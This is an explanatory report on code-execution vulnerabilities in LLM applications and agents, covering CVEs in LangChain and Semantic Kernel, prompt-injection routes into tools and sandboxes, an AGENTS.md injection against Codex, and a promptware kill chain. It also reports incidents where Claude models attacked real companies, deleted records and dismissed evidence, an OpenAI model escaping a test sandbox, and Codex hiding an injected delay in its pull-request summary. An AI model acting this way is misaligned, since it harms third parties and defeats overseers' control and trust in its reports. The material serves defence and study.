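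NVIDIA found the same pattern in two other LangChain components. One turned questions into database queries, and the other turned them into requests to an online service. An attacker could make the second component fetch a different address from the one the developer intended.

### A parser that accepts only arithmetic

Telling the model more firmly to write only mathematics would leave the calculator's sink as powerful as before. A better repair is to replace the sink with one that can only do arithmetic:

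```text
question   = text typed by the user
expression = ask_model("Write an arithmetic expression for: " + question)
tree       = parse_arithmetic(expression)
answer     = calculate(tree)
show(answer)

function calculate(node):
    if node is a number:
        return the number
    if node is one of +, -, *, /:
        left  = calculate(node.left)
        right = calculate(node.right)
        return the result of that operation
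    otherwise:
        reject the whole expression
```

If a customer asks the price of three £30 kettles with 15% off, the model might write `3 * 30 * (1 - 0.15)`. The parser checks that this text contains only numbers, brackets and the four arithmetic operations, and arranges it as a tree that shows the order of operations. The `calculate` function evaluates the tree and returns 76.5.

The parser accepts only arithmetic, so if an attacker makes the model write a program that opens a file, the parser rejects it. Words such as "open" and "import" are outside its grammar. It has no list of forbidden commands that an attacker could search for gaps.

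A very long or deeply nested expression could still tie up the server, so the parser needs limits on length and depth. Powers would need a separate limit, since a short expression can produce a number with billions of digits. An attacker can also make the calculator return a wrong answer, so refunds still need an authorisation check.

The repair also makes the calculator less useful. NVIDIA's example of a legitimate question is the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. The model could write out six terms and add them, but it would struggle with the first thousand, which a Python program could handle in a few lines. The developers could add functions for common tasks of this kind, but they would have to check each one.

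### Repairs that kept a general evaluator

LangChain's own fix was less thorough than the restricted parser above. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374*, LangChain replaced `exec` with NumExpr, a library for fast numerical calculations. But NumExpr's *Release Notes* explain that the library itself calls `eval` on its input. Its developers noticed that many projects seemed to be using it on text from users, so in version 2.8.5 they added a filter that blocks certain characters and most access to the internal attributes of Python objects.

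The flaw then returned. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) reports that a remote attacker could run arbitrary code in LangChain 0.0.245 through NumExpr's `evaluate` function. This flaw also scored 9.8, and LangChain fixed it in version 0.0.308.

In July 2023, LangChain moved every component that had led to a CVE into a separate package called `langchain_experimental`. The new name made the risk clearer to developers, but it did not make the components safe. A later mathematics component in that package passed untrusted input to a function in SymPy, an algebra library, and that function also uses `eval`. Safety's *PyPI* (2024) lists the result as another code execution flaw, CVE-2024-46946.

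LangChain's developers probably chose these libraries because they were made for mathematics, but a library's purpose does not limit what its evaluator can do. Even expr-eval, a JavaScript library meant to evaluate mathematical expressions safely, did not restrict which functions an expression could use, according to OSV's *GHSA-jc85-fpwf-qm7x* (2025).

The Python module asteval is one option between an arithmetic parser and Python's `eval`. It evaluates a large subset of Python without calling `eval` and leaves out the `import` statement, among other things. It can handle many more calculations than an arithmetic parser, but its developers also have more to secure, so an application that needs only arithmetic is safer with the parser.

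### LLMSmith's search for the same flaw

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, presented by Liu, Deng and colleagues in October 2024, describes LLMSmith, a tool they built to search for flaws like the calculator's in 11 frameworks, the libraries developers use to build LLM applications. (RCE stands for remote code execution.) They looked for functions that accept a user's input, involve a language model, and eventually execute code from either the model's reply or the user's input.

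LLMSmith works backwards from a sink such as `exec`. It finds the functions that call the sink, then their callers, and so on until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. This is much faster than mapping a whole framework, because LLMSmith only analyses files that might contain the next caller. It took about four seconds on LangChain, where PyCG, the general analysis tool that Liu and colleagues built on, found no results after more than 24 hours.

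In LangChain, for example, LLMSmith traced a path to `exec` from a function for asking questions about a spreadsheet. A developer could use that function without realising that it runs code. Across the frameworks, LLMSmith found 51 such chains of calls. Liu and colleagues checked them by hand and got 44 to execute arbitrary code. In some of the others, the attacker could not control the text that reached the function that runs code. In Auto-GPT, an early agent, the code ran in an isolated container.

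"Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps" reports 20 vulnerabilities in LLM frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. Thirteen received CVE numbers, and six had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

The team then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. A model can output a plausible result without running any code, so they first asked each application for results that a model can't reliably guess, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. Twenty applications passed this test. The team successfully attacked 17 applications, of which 16 allowed code execution and one allowed database injection. Fourteen gave the team lasting control of the server, and in four of those they could also obtain full administrator rights.

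The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with public source code (58.3%) and on 3 of the 27 without it (11.1%). The public code helped the team confirm that an application was vulnerable and see how to exploit it. Some of the applications without public code may not have used the vulnerable functions.

| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 17 |
| The application malfunctioned | 13 |
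| The application could not run code | 10 |
| The application restricted what users could type | 3 |
| The code ran in the user's own browser | 2 |
| Other or unknown reasons | 6 |

Running the code in the user's browser protects the server, because the attacker's program never reaches it. However, browser versions of Python support fewer libraries and can load slowly, which may be why only two applications used one.

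The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the framework versions date from 2023 and early 2024 and some of the applications were experiments that barely worked. Liu and colleagues also chose applications that looked vulnerable, so the one-in-three figure is not an estimate for LLM applications in general. Still, the study shows that several independent teams had made LangChain's mistake, and that people could exploit it on working websites.

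### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

In May 2026, Microsoft described two newer flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Both come from trusting the model with something an attacker could influence, although neither involves an application that openly runs the model's code on the host.

Microsoft demonstrated the first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel filtered out hotels in other cities before comparing the rest with the request. It built this filter by pasting the city name into the text of a Python function and passing the result to `eval`.

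The tool was meant to take a city name, but it accepted any text from the model. That text could end the name early and continue as code, as in SQL injection. Microsoft's researchers used a single prompt to make the agent open the calculator on its host, a common way to prove code execution without doing damage. The attack required that the agent use the framework's in-memory data store for this search with default settings, and that the attacker be able to influence the agent's input.

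Before running a filter, the Semantic Kernel framework checked that the text was a single function, searched it for names on a list of dangerous operations and removed access to Python's built-in functions. The researchers still got past these protections, because Python has many ways to perform the same operation and the list did not cover them all.

The repair, in version 1.39.4 of Semantic Kernel's Python package, mostly replaces the list of forbidden operations with lists of permitted ones. A filter may now contain only simple elements such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and it may call only approved functions. The only variable it can name is the record it is checking. Semantic Kernel still blocks certain dangerous attributes. A simpler design would generate no code for this search, since prewritten code can compare each hotel's city with "Paris".

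The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involved a tool that runs the model's Python programs in a cloud sandbox, separate from the host. Functions on the host copy files into and out of this sandbox. In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, the developers accidentally labelled the download function as a tool that the model could call. This let the model choose where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the location.

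Saving a file can lead to code execution if the file is put where the host will later run it. The sandbox worked as designed, but the attacker could get around it because the developers had given the model a function that worked both inside the sandbox and on the host.

In version 1.71.0, Microsoft removed the label, so the model can no longer call the function. It also added a check that the file is going to a permitted folder when developers call the function from their own code. The upload function had a similar problem in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any file on the host, so an attacker could use prompt injection to copy secrets such as access keys into the sandbox. Microsoft added protections for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

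A search like LLMSmith's, which starts from functions that execute code, would probably have missed the second flaw because the path ends at a function that saves files. Microsoft advises developers to treat every tool argument that the model can influence as though an attacker had written it. That means checking what the argument contains in the hotel search and asking whether the model needs the download function at all.

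Microsoft also notes that an update does not reveal whether somebody has already exploited the flaw. It recommends checking the host's records from the whole time the vulnerable version was running for signs such as an agent unexpectedly starting a command line. If anything looks suspicious, the operator should replace every credential the agent could use.

### The LiLCVE study

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) separated code execution and similar flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model from those that merely occur in LLM software. They call the first group "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities and their dataset LiLCVE.

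The study started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Three public databases contained 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities in these components. Five researchers independently traced how an attacker would exploit each vulnerability and settled their disagreements by discussion. They left a case out of the LLM-in-the-loop group if the evidence was insufficient.

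Ma and colleagues classed only 41 of the 2,888 records (1.4%) as describing flaws that depended on the model's behaviour. They classed another 75 as involving LLM systems but not the model's behaviour, and the remaining 2,772 as unrelated to LLMs. They sorted the 41 into five types.

| Type | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The application executes code or an expression that the model wrote | 20 | CVE-2023-29374, LangChain's calculator |
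| A database executes a query that the model wrote | 7 | CVE-2024-12911 in LlamaIndex, a framework for searching documents |
| The model chooses a tool or its arguments | 7 | CVE-2025-5273 in a server that converts files and web pages to text |
| The application displays the model's output unsafely | 4 | CVE-2024-3402 in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface |
| The application parses the model's output or passes it on unsafely | 3 | CVE-2025-9141 in vLLM, software for running models |

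Of these 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) have a critical rating in the public databases. Ma and colleagues found lower shares among other flaws in LLM software and among conventional vulnerabilities, but they report the differences inconsistently, as 15.5% and 30.3% in the abstract and as 28.8% and 35.1% in the body of the paper. If these are percentage points, about 36% of the other flaws in LLM software were critical according to the abstract, and about 22% according to the body.

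The sample is also small. If the 41 flaws were a random selection, the 95% range for the true critical share would run from about 36% to 66%. But they come from projects that someone thought worth a bounty, and the databases can include only flaws that people found and published.

The mix of flaws may explain much of the severity. Of the 41 flaws, 20 let an attacker run code, and such flaws tend to receive high scores whether or not a model is involved. A fairer test would compare these 20 with code execution flaws in ordinary software. The figures support the narrower conclusion that published flaws in these projects are often serious when an attacker needs the model to exploit them.

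Ma and colleagues also tested how well AI systems could repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of four models and five repair tools. A repair had to stop several versions of the attack without breaking the software's normal functions. On average, the systems fixed 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 10.8 percentage points less than for other flaws in LLM software. When they adjusted for all the other factors they considered together, the difference shrank but stayed in the same direction. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex, so newer ones would probably do better.

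ChuanhuChatGPT displayed HTML from the model without removing dangerous parts. One AI system tried to fix this by adding a check to the code that prepares ordinary messages, but the repair failed because messages in another format skipped that code. The human developers put the check at the last step before display, which every message passes through. Code execution sinks were often easier to repair, perhaps because a call to `exec` or `eval` is easy to find. The best combination fixed 15 of the 20 flaws of that type.

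### Old weaknesses with a new route

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories on GitHub from January 2025 to January 2026 and found no new class of coding weakness. This seems to contradict the idea that LLM vulnerabilities form a distinct group.

Advisories classify weaknesses using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue. The most frequent label in the study was code injection, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. All three problems are much older than LLM applications. Advisory writers choose from existing labels, so the data could hardly have shown new kinds of weakness clearly. But the catalogue had a plausible label for most of these flaws, which is some evidence that the underlying mistakes are familiar.

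Shifat and colleagues also read a random sample of 100 advisories about software likely connected to LLMs and labeled them using OWASP's 2025 list of risks, sometimes giving one advisory several labels. They assigned supply chain risks to 44 advisories, excessive agency to 20, prompt injection to 18 and improper handling of the model's output to 12. Seven advisories involved all of the last three risks. In those cases, an attacker influenced the model, the application failed to check the output, and the output reached something that could take actions.

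The two studies are compatible because they classify different parts of the same flaw. Shifat and colleagues' main result concerns the faulty operation in the code, while Ma and colleagues examine how the attacker's text reaches that operation. The flaw in LangChain's calculator fits both classifications. INCIBE classifies it as injection, a long-established category, but the attacker's text reached `exec` through a model that was supposed to answer a mathematics question.

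Both descriptions are useful to a developer. Familiar weaknesses have known remedies, and existing code-checking tools can find calls to `exec`. But these tools also need to treat the model's output as untrusted, or they may miss that a stranger's text can reach the call. Advisories have no field that records whether an attack needs a model, so Shifat and colleagues had to search for relevant ones by keyword and may have missed some. They also had to check each package by hand, and found that 33 of the 133 affected packages had little to do with LLMs.

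### Model files that contain programs

Attackers can exploit some code execution flaws in LLM software without a prompt. Developers store a model's weights in a file, and some file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers. A file in Python's pickle format, for example, can specify functions for the computer to call while it rebuilds the stored data. This rebuilding of working objects is called deserialization, and it is unsafe when the data can determine which code runs.

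Ma and colleagues give the example of CVE-2024-11394 in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running models. A malicious model file in the Trax format could execute code as soon as the library loaded it. Ma and colleagues do not count this as an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability because the attack was over before the model received input or produced output. InvokeAI, an image-generation program, had a similar flaw.

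An attacker who uses such a file reaches the host without bypassing a guardrail or injecting a prompt, so refusal training, output filters and limits on tools do not stop this attack. Developers can use a format that stores only numbers and descriptions of them, such as safetensors, and get model files from sources they trust. If they must open an unfamiliar file in a riskier format, they should do so on a machine with nothing valuable on it.

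This kind of flaw matters most to people who download models. A shop that sends its customers' messages to a model on another company's servers never loads the weights itself, but it still depends on that company to load them safely.

### Coding agents

A coding agent writes and runs programs for a software developer. Running arbitrary programs is a normal part of its job, though it would be a fault in a calculator. A parser that allowed only arithmetic or a ban on `exec` would be useless here. The agent's security therefore depends on whose instructions it follows.

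The code an agent runs does not always show whose instructions the agent is following. A command that deletes a folder may be exactly what the developer wanted, or it may come from a comment that a stranger left in the project. A coding agent reads a great deal of other people's text, including documentation, bug reports, web pages and the output of other programs. The attack on Antigravity used a web page, and Alibaba Cloud's error messages could have reached an agent during ordinary work. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) warn that an attacker may be able to control the model behind an agent, and advise developers to choose the agent's tools with that in mind.

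In 2023, NVIDIA proposed a strict rule that once several parties have contributed text to a model's input, any action should have only the rights of the least privileged party. If the shop's coding agent read a customer's bug report, it could then do only what that customer may do, so it could not change the shop's code to fix the bug. A practical system has to relax the rule somewhere, for example by letting the agent prepare a change that a developer reviews before it takes effect.

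A coding agent can also run an attacker's code without following any malicious instruction. Suppose a stranger offers an improvement to an open-source project, and the developer asks the agent to check it. The agent may sensibly run the project's tests, but the stranger may have changed those too, in which case the stranger's code runs on the developer's computer. Human reviewers take the same risk when they run unfamiliar code, but an agent may do so far more often, and the developer may not know which files it ran.

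Such an attack may involve no faulty code for a CVE entry to describe, because the model writes a reasonable command, the agent executes it, and every component works as designed. Counts of published vulnerabilities such as LiLCVE may therefore be a poor measure of how often coding agents run programs for attackers.

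## What code can reach once it runs

The harm from code execution depends on where the program runs. A short program might list every file it can open, print its environment variables and try to contact the attacker's server. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords and access keys. In an empty sandbox without a network, the program finds nothing of value and can't reach the server. On a developer's laptop, the same program could collect the keys to a company's source code.

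Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that failure could do, or "blast radius". Safeguards and training have reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier.

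### The same program in five places

The table shows what the attacker's program could typically reach in each of five places where the online shop, or one of its developers, might run it.

| Where it runs | Files | Secrets | Networks | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser sandbox | None on the shop's server | The chat and the login session, if the program can reach the page around it | Sites that the browser's rules allow | None directly |
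| Short-lived container without a network | Those the application copied in for the task | None, if the developers kept them out | None | None, unless the program escapes |
| Container holding credentials | Those copied in for the task | The credentials | Services that the network rules allow | Everyone whose data the credentials unlock |
| Developer's laptop | Everything the developer can open | Cloud keys, code-hosting tokens, saved passwords | The internet, the office network and services on the laptop | Colleagues and customers, through the developer's accounts |
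| Production server | The application's code, logs and uploads | The database password and the payment key | The shop's internal systems | All customers |

A browser sandbox protects the shop's server, but the person using the page is still at some risk. A program triggered by a planted product review runs in another customer's browser, where it may be able to read the chat or use that customer's login. The developers can prevent this by running the program in a separate frame with no access to the rest of the page.

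A container without network access can still leak data because the program's results go back to the model. If the application copies the whole order table into the container to calculate one refund, the program can print the table and the model can repeat it in the chat. Copying in only that customer's order is safer.

An attacker who obtains credentials can do damage without escaping from the container. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* describes a flaw in the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex did not safely handle the names of code branches, so an attacker could put commands in a name and steal the token that Codex used to log in to GitHub. The attack could affect several users who shared a repository. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

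Coding agents on a laptop usually run commands with the developer's permissions. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files that commonly hold secrets such as cloud credentials, plain-text Git passwords and tokens for publishing software packages. An attacker who can write files can also change a file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, so the attack continues after the agent's session ends.

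A production server often uses one process and one database password for all customers. NVIDIA warns that running model-generated code there without enough isolation can expose the full application environment.

The rows are only roughly ordered by severity. A container that holds an administrator's cloud key may be more dangerous than a trainee's laptop, and a server whose database account can read only one table may be less dangerous than either.

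### Process restrictions

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. Each request to the kernel is a system call. Sandboxes either limit these calls or send them to something other than the host's kernel.

The lightest method is to restrict an ordinary process. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux can limit a program, and any other programs it starts, to certain folders. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that this is important for agents because an application can inspect a command before running it but cannot see what a script does once the script is running.

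Process restrictions add very little computing time. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and virtual machines can be disproportionate for an agent's shortest programs, some of which run for only 50 milliseconds. Its design uses process restrictions, with a target startup time of under 10 milliseconds.

A restricted process still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let it escape. Developers can also leave parts of the agent unrestricted. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but that the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments) run directly on the host. An attacker who can change the agent's configuration from inside the sandbox may therefore get a command to run outside it later. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from making any such changes, even with the user's approval.

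### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of files, running processes and the network, so the program normally cannot see the host's other programs. Containers add little overhead and are familiar to most developers. However, they share the host's kernel, so *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. A careless setting can also defeat the isolation. For example, if a developer makes a home folder available in the container, the program can read the keys stored there.

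gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. This substitute is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself, so malicious code must first find a flaw in gVisor and then still has only limited access to the real kernel. According to Anthropic, gVisor barely slows pure calculation, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower.

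A micro virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that an attacker would have to escape the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM, to reach the host. Cloud providers run customers' code in microVMs. When AWS introduced its Firecracker microVMs, they could start in 125 milliseconds and used about 5 MiB of memory each. NVIDIA considers the overhead modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for the model.

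A microVM can fail to contain code because of flaws in its monitor or connections that developers add on purpose, such as Semantic Kernel's download function. It also doesn't protect secrets that developers put inside it.

The right way to isolate code depends on the job. According to Willison's (2026) notes on *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic uses gVisor for Claude.ai, process restrictions for Claude Code on a user's computer and a full virtual machine for Cowork, its agent for office work.

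### How five sandbox products compared

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five sandbox products with their default settings on the same machine. One set of tests checked whether a program in the sandbox could read details of the host, such as its processor model or the serial numbers of its disks. Another checked whether the program could reach 14 kernel features and devices connected with past attacks. In both sets, a lower number is better because it means the program could read or reach less.

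| Product | Type of isolation | Host details leaked, out of 28 | Risky features reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | MicroVM | 0 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 11 |
| arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 12 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 2 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 11 |

The last column makes microVMs look weaker than they are. Most of the features a program can reach in a microVM belong to the microVM's own kernel, so an attacker who exploits one is usually still inside the microVM. In Daytona, these features belong to the host's kernel. But arrakis also gave programs access to the processor's virtualisation functions, which exposes more of the system to attack. An operator could turn this access off.

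Settings and updates also mattered. Daytona ran its containers in privileged mode, which disables several normal protections. Operators would have had to change Daytona's source code to add five of the seven protective layers that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined. The developers of the underlying isolation software generally had a fix ready when they announced a flaw, but some products were using versions more than a year old. For an operator who already uses microVMs, installing updates promptly may therefore reduce risk more than switching to another brand.

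The study assumes that one operator runs untrusted code on its own machine. It did not test whether one customer could attack another, so a company that runs many customers' programs on the same host would need further evidence.

### Outbound network rules

An attacker's program needs an outbound connection to send stolen files directly or to receive new commands. The strongest rule is to block all connections, which suits the shop's refund calculator. A coding agent may need to download libraries, so its operator usually permits a short list of domains. If the list leaves out a domain the agent needs, legitimate tasks fail or the user has to approve connections one by one.

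Some programs ignore the setting that routes their requests through a proxy, a server that checks and forwards requests. A safer design gives the sandbox no outside network connection except a channel to the proxy, so programs that ignore the setting cannot connect at all.

An allowlist, as such a list is called, has two main weaknesses:

- A permitted site can receive or relay stolen data, as in EchoLeak. An attacker might, for instance, have an account on a permitted code-hosting service.
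- A proxy that does not decrypt traffic relies on the name of the site that the program gives, which may not be its real destination. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check, but the operator must install a certificate in the sandbox and protect a server that sees everything the agent sends.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes attacks by the company's red team on agents it assessed over six months. Where outbound network rules were strict, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They still often obtained credentials by getting the agent to include them in its replies. Network rules cannot stop these leaks, because the application is supposed to deliver the replies.

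### Keeping credentials away from the code

Developers often pass secrets to a program through environment variables, which avoids saving them to disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the developers' own code runs in the container. The practice is unsafe when an agent can run commands there, because one short command prints all the variables.

A better method is to keep the key in a proxy outside the sandbox. The shop's program could request an order without a key, and the proxy would add the key and forward the request. An attacker who controls the program cannot copy the key but can still misuse it through the proxy, so the proxy needs the same authorisation checks as a tool call.

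The shop can also issue a key that works for 10 minutes and only for one customer's orders. An attacker who finds this key in a log the next day cannot use it. The time limit does little against a malicious program that is already running, since it can misuse the key within seconds, but the restriction to one customer limits the damage. The shop has to run a service that issues these keys, and long tasks have to renew them.

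These arrangements can take extra work to set up. *Tracekit Box*, which describes a competing system, reports that none of the four existing agent sandboxes it discusses, as far as its authors know, lets an agent use credentials that stay outside the sandbox without additional setup. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* proposes moving agents from employees' computers to a separate virtual machine for each user, with proxies that hold the credentials and outbound connections blocked by default.

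The sandbox should be short-lived too. One that runs for months accumulates old source code, downloaded libraries and forgotten passwords that an attacker could later find. NVIDIA suggests deleting the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly. Rebuilding more often means spending more time reinstalling the agent's tools.

### A local service in AutoGen Studio

Network rules often don't cover connections that stay within one computer. Developers run many services on "localhost", the address a computer uses to connect to itself. Other machines cannot reach a service that listens only there, so developers sometimes don't require a login. This is risky if an agent on the same computer opens web pages written by strangers.

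In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack on AutoGen Studio, a tool for building and testing agents. Its researchers made a simple agent that summarises web pages and ran it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. When the agent opened a malicious page, a script on that page connected to AutoGen Studio and made it open the calculator. The user only had to give the agent the page's address.

Three mistakes made this possible:

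- AutoGen Studio accepted connections that appeared to come from the same computer.
- It skipped the login check for connections to MCP servers. The developers had intended the code that handled these connections to do its own check, but they never added one. Turning on logins for the rest of the application did not help.
- It let the connection request specify which program to start as an MCP server, and it accepted any program.

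AutoGen Studio's first check refused connections from pages on outside sites. It relied on the browser to report the page's site when a script opens this kind of connection. Microsoft explains that the agent's browser passed the check because it ran on the developer's computer. This explanation seems incomplete, since a browser normally reports the page's site wherever it runs. But software other than a browser can report any site, so the check could not replace a login.

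The browser's sandbox would not have contained the attack, because the script stayed in the browser while AutoGen Studio started the calculator under the developer's account. A real attacker could have started a program that reads the developer's files and keys.

AutoGen's developers fixed the flaw before it appeared in any packaged release. Only people who had built AutoGen Studio from the development code during a certain period were exposed. In the repaired version, connections to MCP servers go through the normal login check. The server also stores the program's details in advance, so a connection request can no longer supply them.

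Microsoft recommends requiring a login for sensitive local services and letting only approved programs run as MCP servers. It also advises running a web-browsing agent under a separate user account, or in a container or virtual machine. A separate account would keep the agent away from the developer's files, but the agent could still connect to a local service that has no login. Developers who choose this option therefore also need to fix the service.

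### A compromised library in Codex

An attacker who can already run code in a sandbox may gain more by influencing an agent that works there. NVIDIA's red team tested this with Codex in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The team created a small programming project that used a malicious library, then asked Codex to change the project's greeting. Codex worked in a new, isolated container with internet access turned off.

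The library's code ran while the container prepared the project. It detected that it was in a Codex container and created a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read for a project's instructions. Codex followed the malicious instructions in this file and added a five-minute delay to the program. It submitted the change as a pull request, a proposal for the project's developers to accept. The pull request's summary did not mention the delay.

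NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI replied on 19 August that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised library, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment because the attacker must already be able to run code. But it argued that the attack adds something new to this familiar risk, since the library can redirect the agent and the agent can adapt to the project. It also doubted that people can reliably catch such changes by reading the code.

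OpenAI had a strong argument. A project that includes a malicious library will probably run it again on developers' computers and on the production server, where it can do much more than add a delay. The library could also have changed the project's files without using Codex.

The library's code was confined to a temporary container without internet access, but the pull request still gave the attacker a way to get a change out of it. If a developer accepted the change, it would remain in the project even after someone removed the library. The misleading summary would make developers more likely to accept it, although anyone who read the changed lines could see the delay. NVIDIA also suggests that attackers could use this method to run code in the automatic checks that many projects perform on pull requests, which may have access to other credentials.

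eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its workflows for code repositories and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input after researchers demonstrated persistent attacks through the file.

NVIDIA recommends using exact, checked versions of libraries and protecting instruction files from changes. In this case the library wrote the file, so a rule that restricted only the agent's editing tool would not have stopped the change. The operating system has to block every process in the container from changing the file.

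### Anthropic's open internet connection

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. No outside attacker was involved. The models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

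Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search. Neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, months after the earliest incident.

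The consequences varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it in less than an hour. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records.
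- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic initially considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it put more of the blame on the models' behaviour. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it now thinks it was a mistake to remove some alignment exercises from Mythos 5's training.

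The models ran without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic normally adds to its public products. The company says the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A sealed network still matters for testing, because evaluators remove the filters on purpose to measure what a model can do. Newer models also remain a risk. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

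Even a microVM allows any connection its operator leaves open, so a stronger type of sandbox would not have corrected the error. A stronger sandbox is more relevant to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and added a monitor that can stop a model before it acts. Outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now block internet access by default, keep access keys outside the sandbox and check the configuration before every evaluation. Before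 the real test, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

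## How one failure leads to another and which designs prevent it

An attacker might bypass a model's guardrails, use the model to get a password, and then use the password to run a program on the host. But many attacks skip a layer or go through the layers in reverse order, so strong guardrails alone don't protect everything beneath them.

### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a series of stages that an attacker completes on the way to a goal. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply this idea to what they call promptware: text, images or audio that make an application's model carry out malicious activity. Their chain has seven stages:

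1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's input through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak makes the model do something that its training or system prompt forbids.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected text makes the model find out which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays in a mailbox, a document or the assistant's long-term memory and returns in later conversations.
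5. Command and control: the model repeatedly fetches new instructions from a place the attacker controls.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the result they wanted, such as stolen data, a payment or a running program.

Attackers can skip, merge or reorder most of these stages, and Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification. But command and control requires persistence, because an attacker cannot keep directing an assistant that retains nothing from the attack after the conversation ends. Persistence also varies in strength. A planted email affects the assistant only when a search retrieves it, whereas text in the assistant's long-term memory enters every later conversation.

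In the second stage, privilege escalation means getting the model to use abilities it already has but would otherwise refuse to use. Unlike in ordinary computing, the attacker gains no new rights, such as an administrator's, so a jailbroken shop chatbot can still call only the tools its developers connected.

The chain also groups forbidden text, stolen data and code execution in its last stage. It describes how far an attack has progressed, not how much of the system the attacker controls.

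### Thirty-six attacks, stage by stage

Brodt and colleagues applied the chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

By this count, 22 attacks went through four or more stages, and counting the attacks the paper lists individually gives the same number. The abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction "at least fifteen", which is the figure for the last period alone. The 21 may come from a passage that mentions only two five-stage attacks in 2024, while the table lists three.

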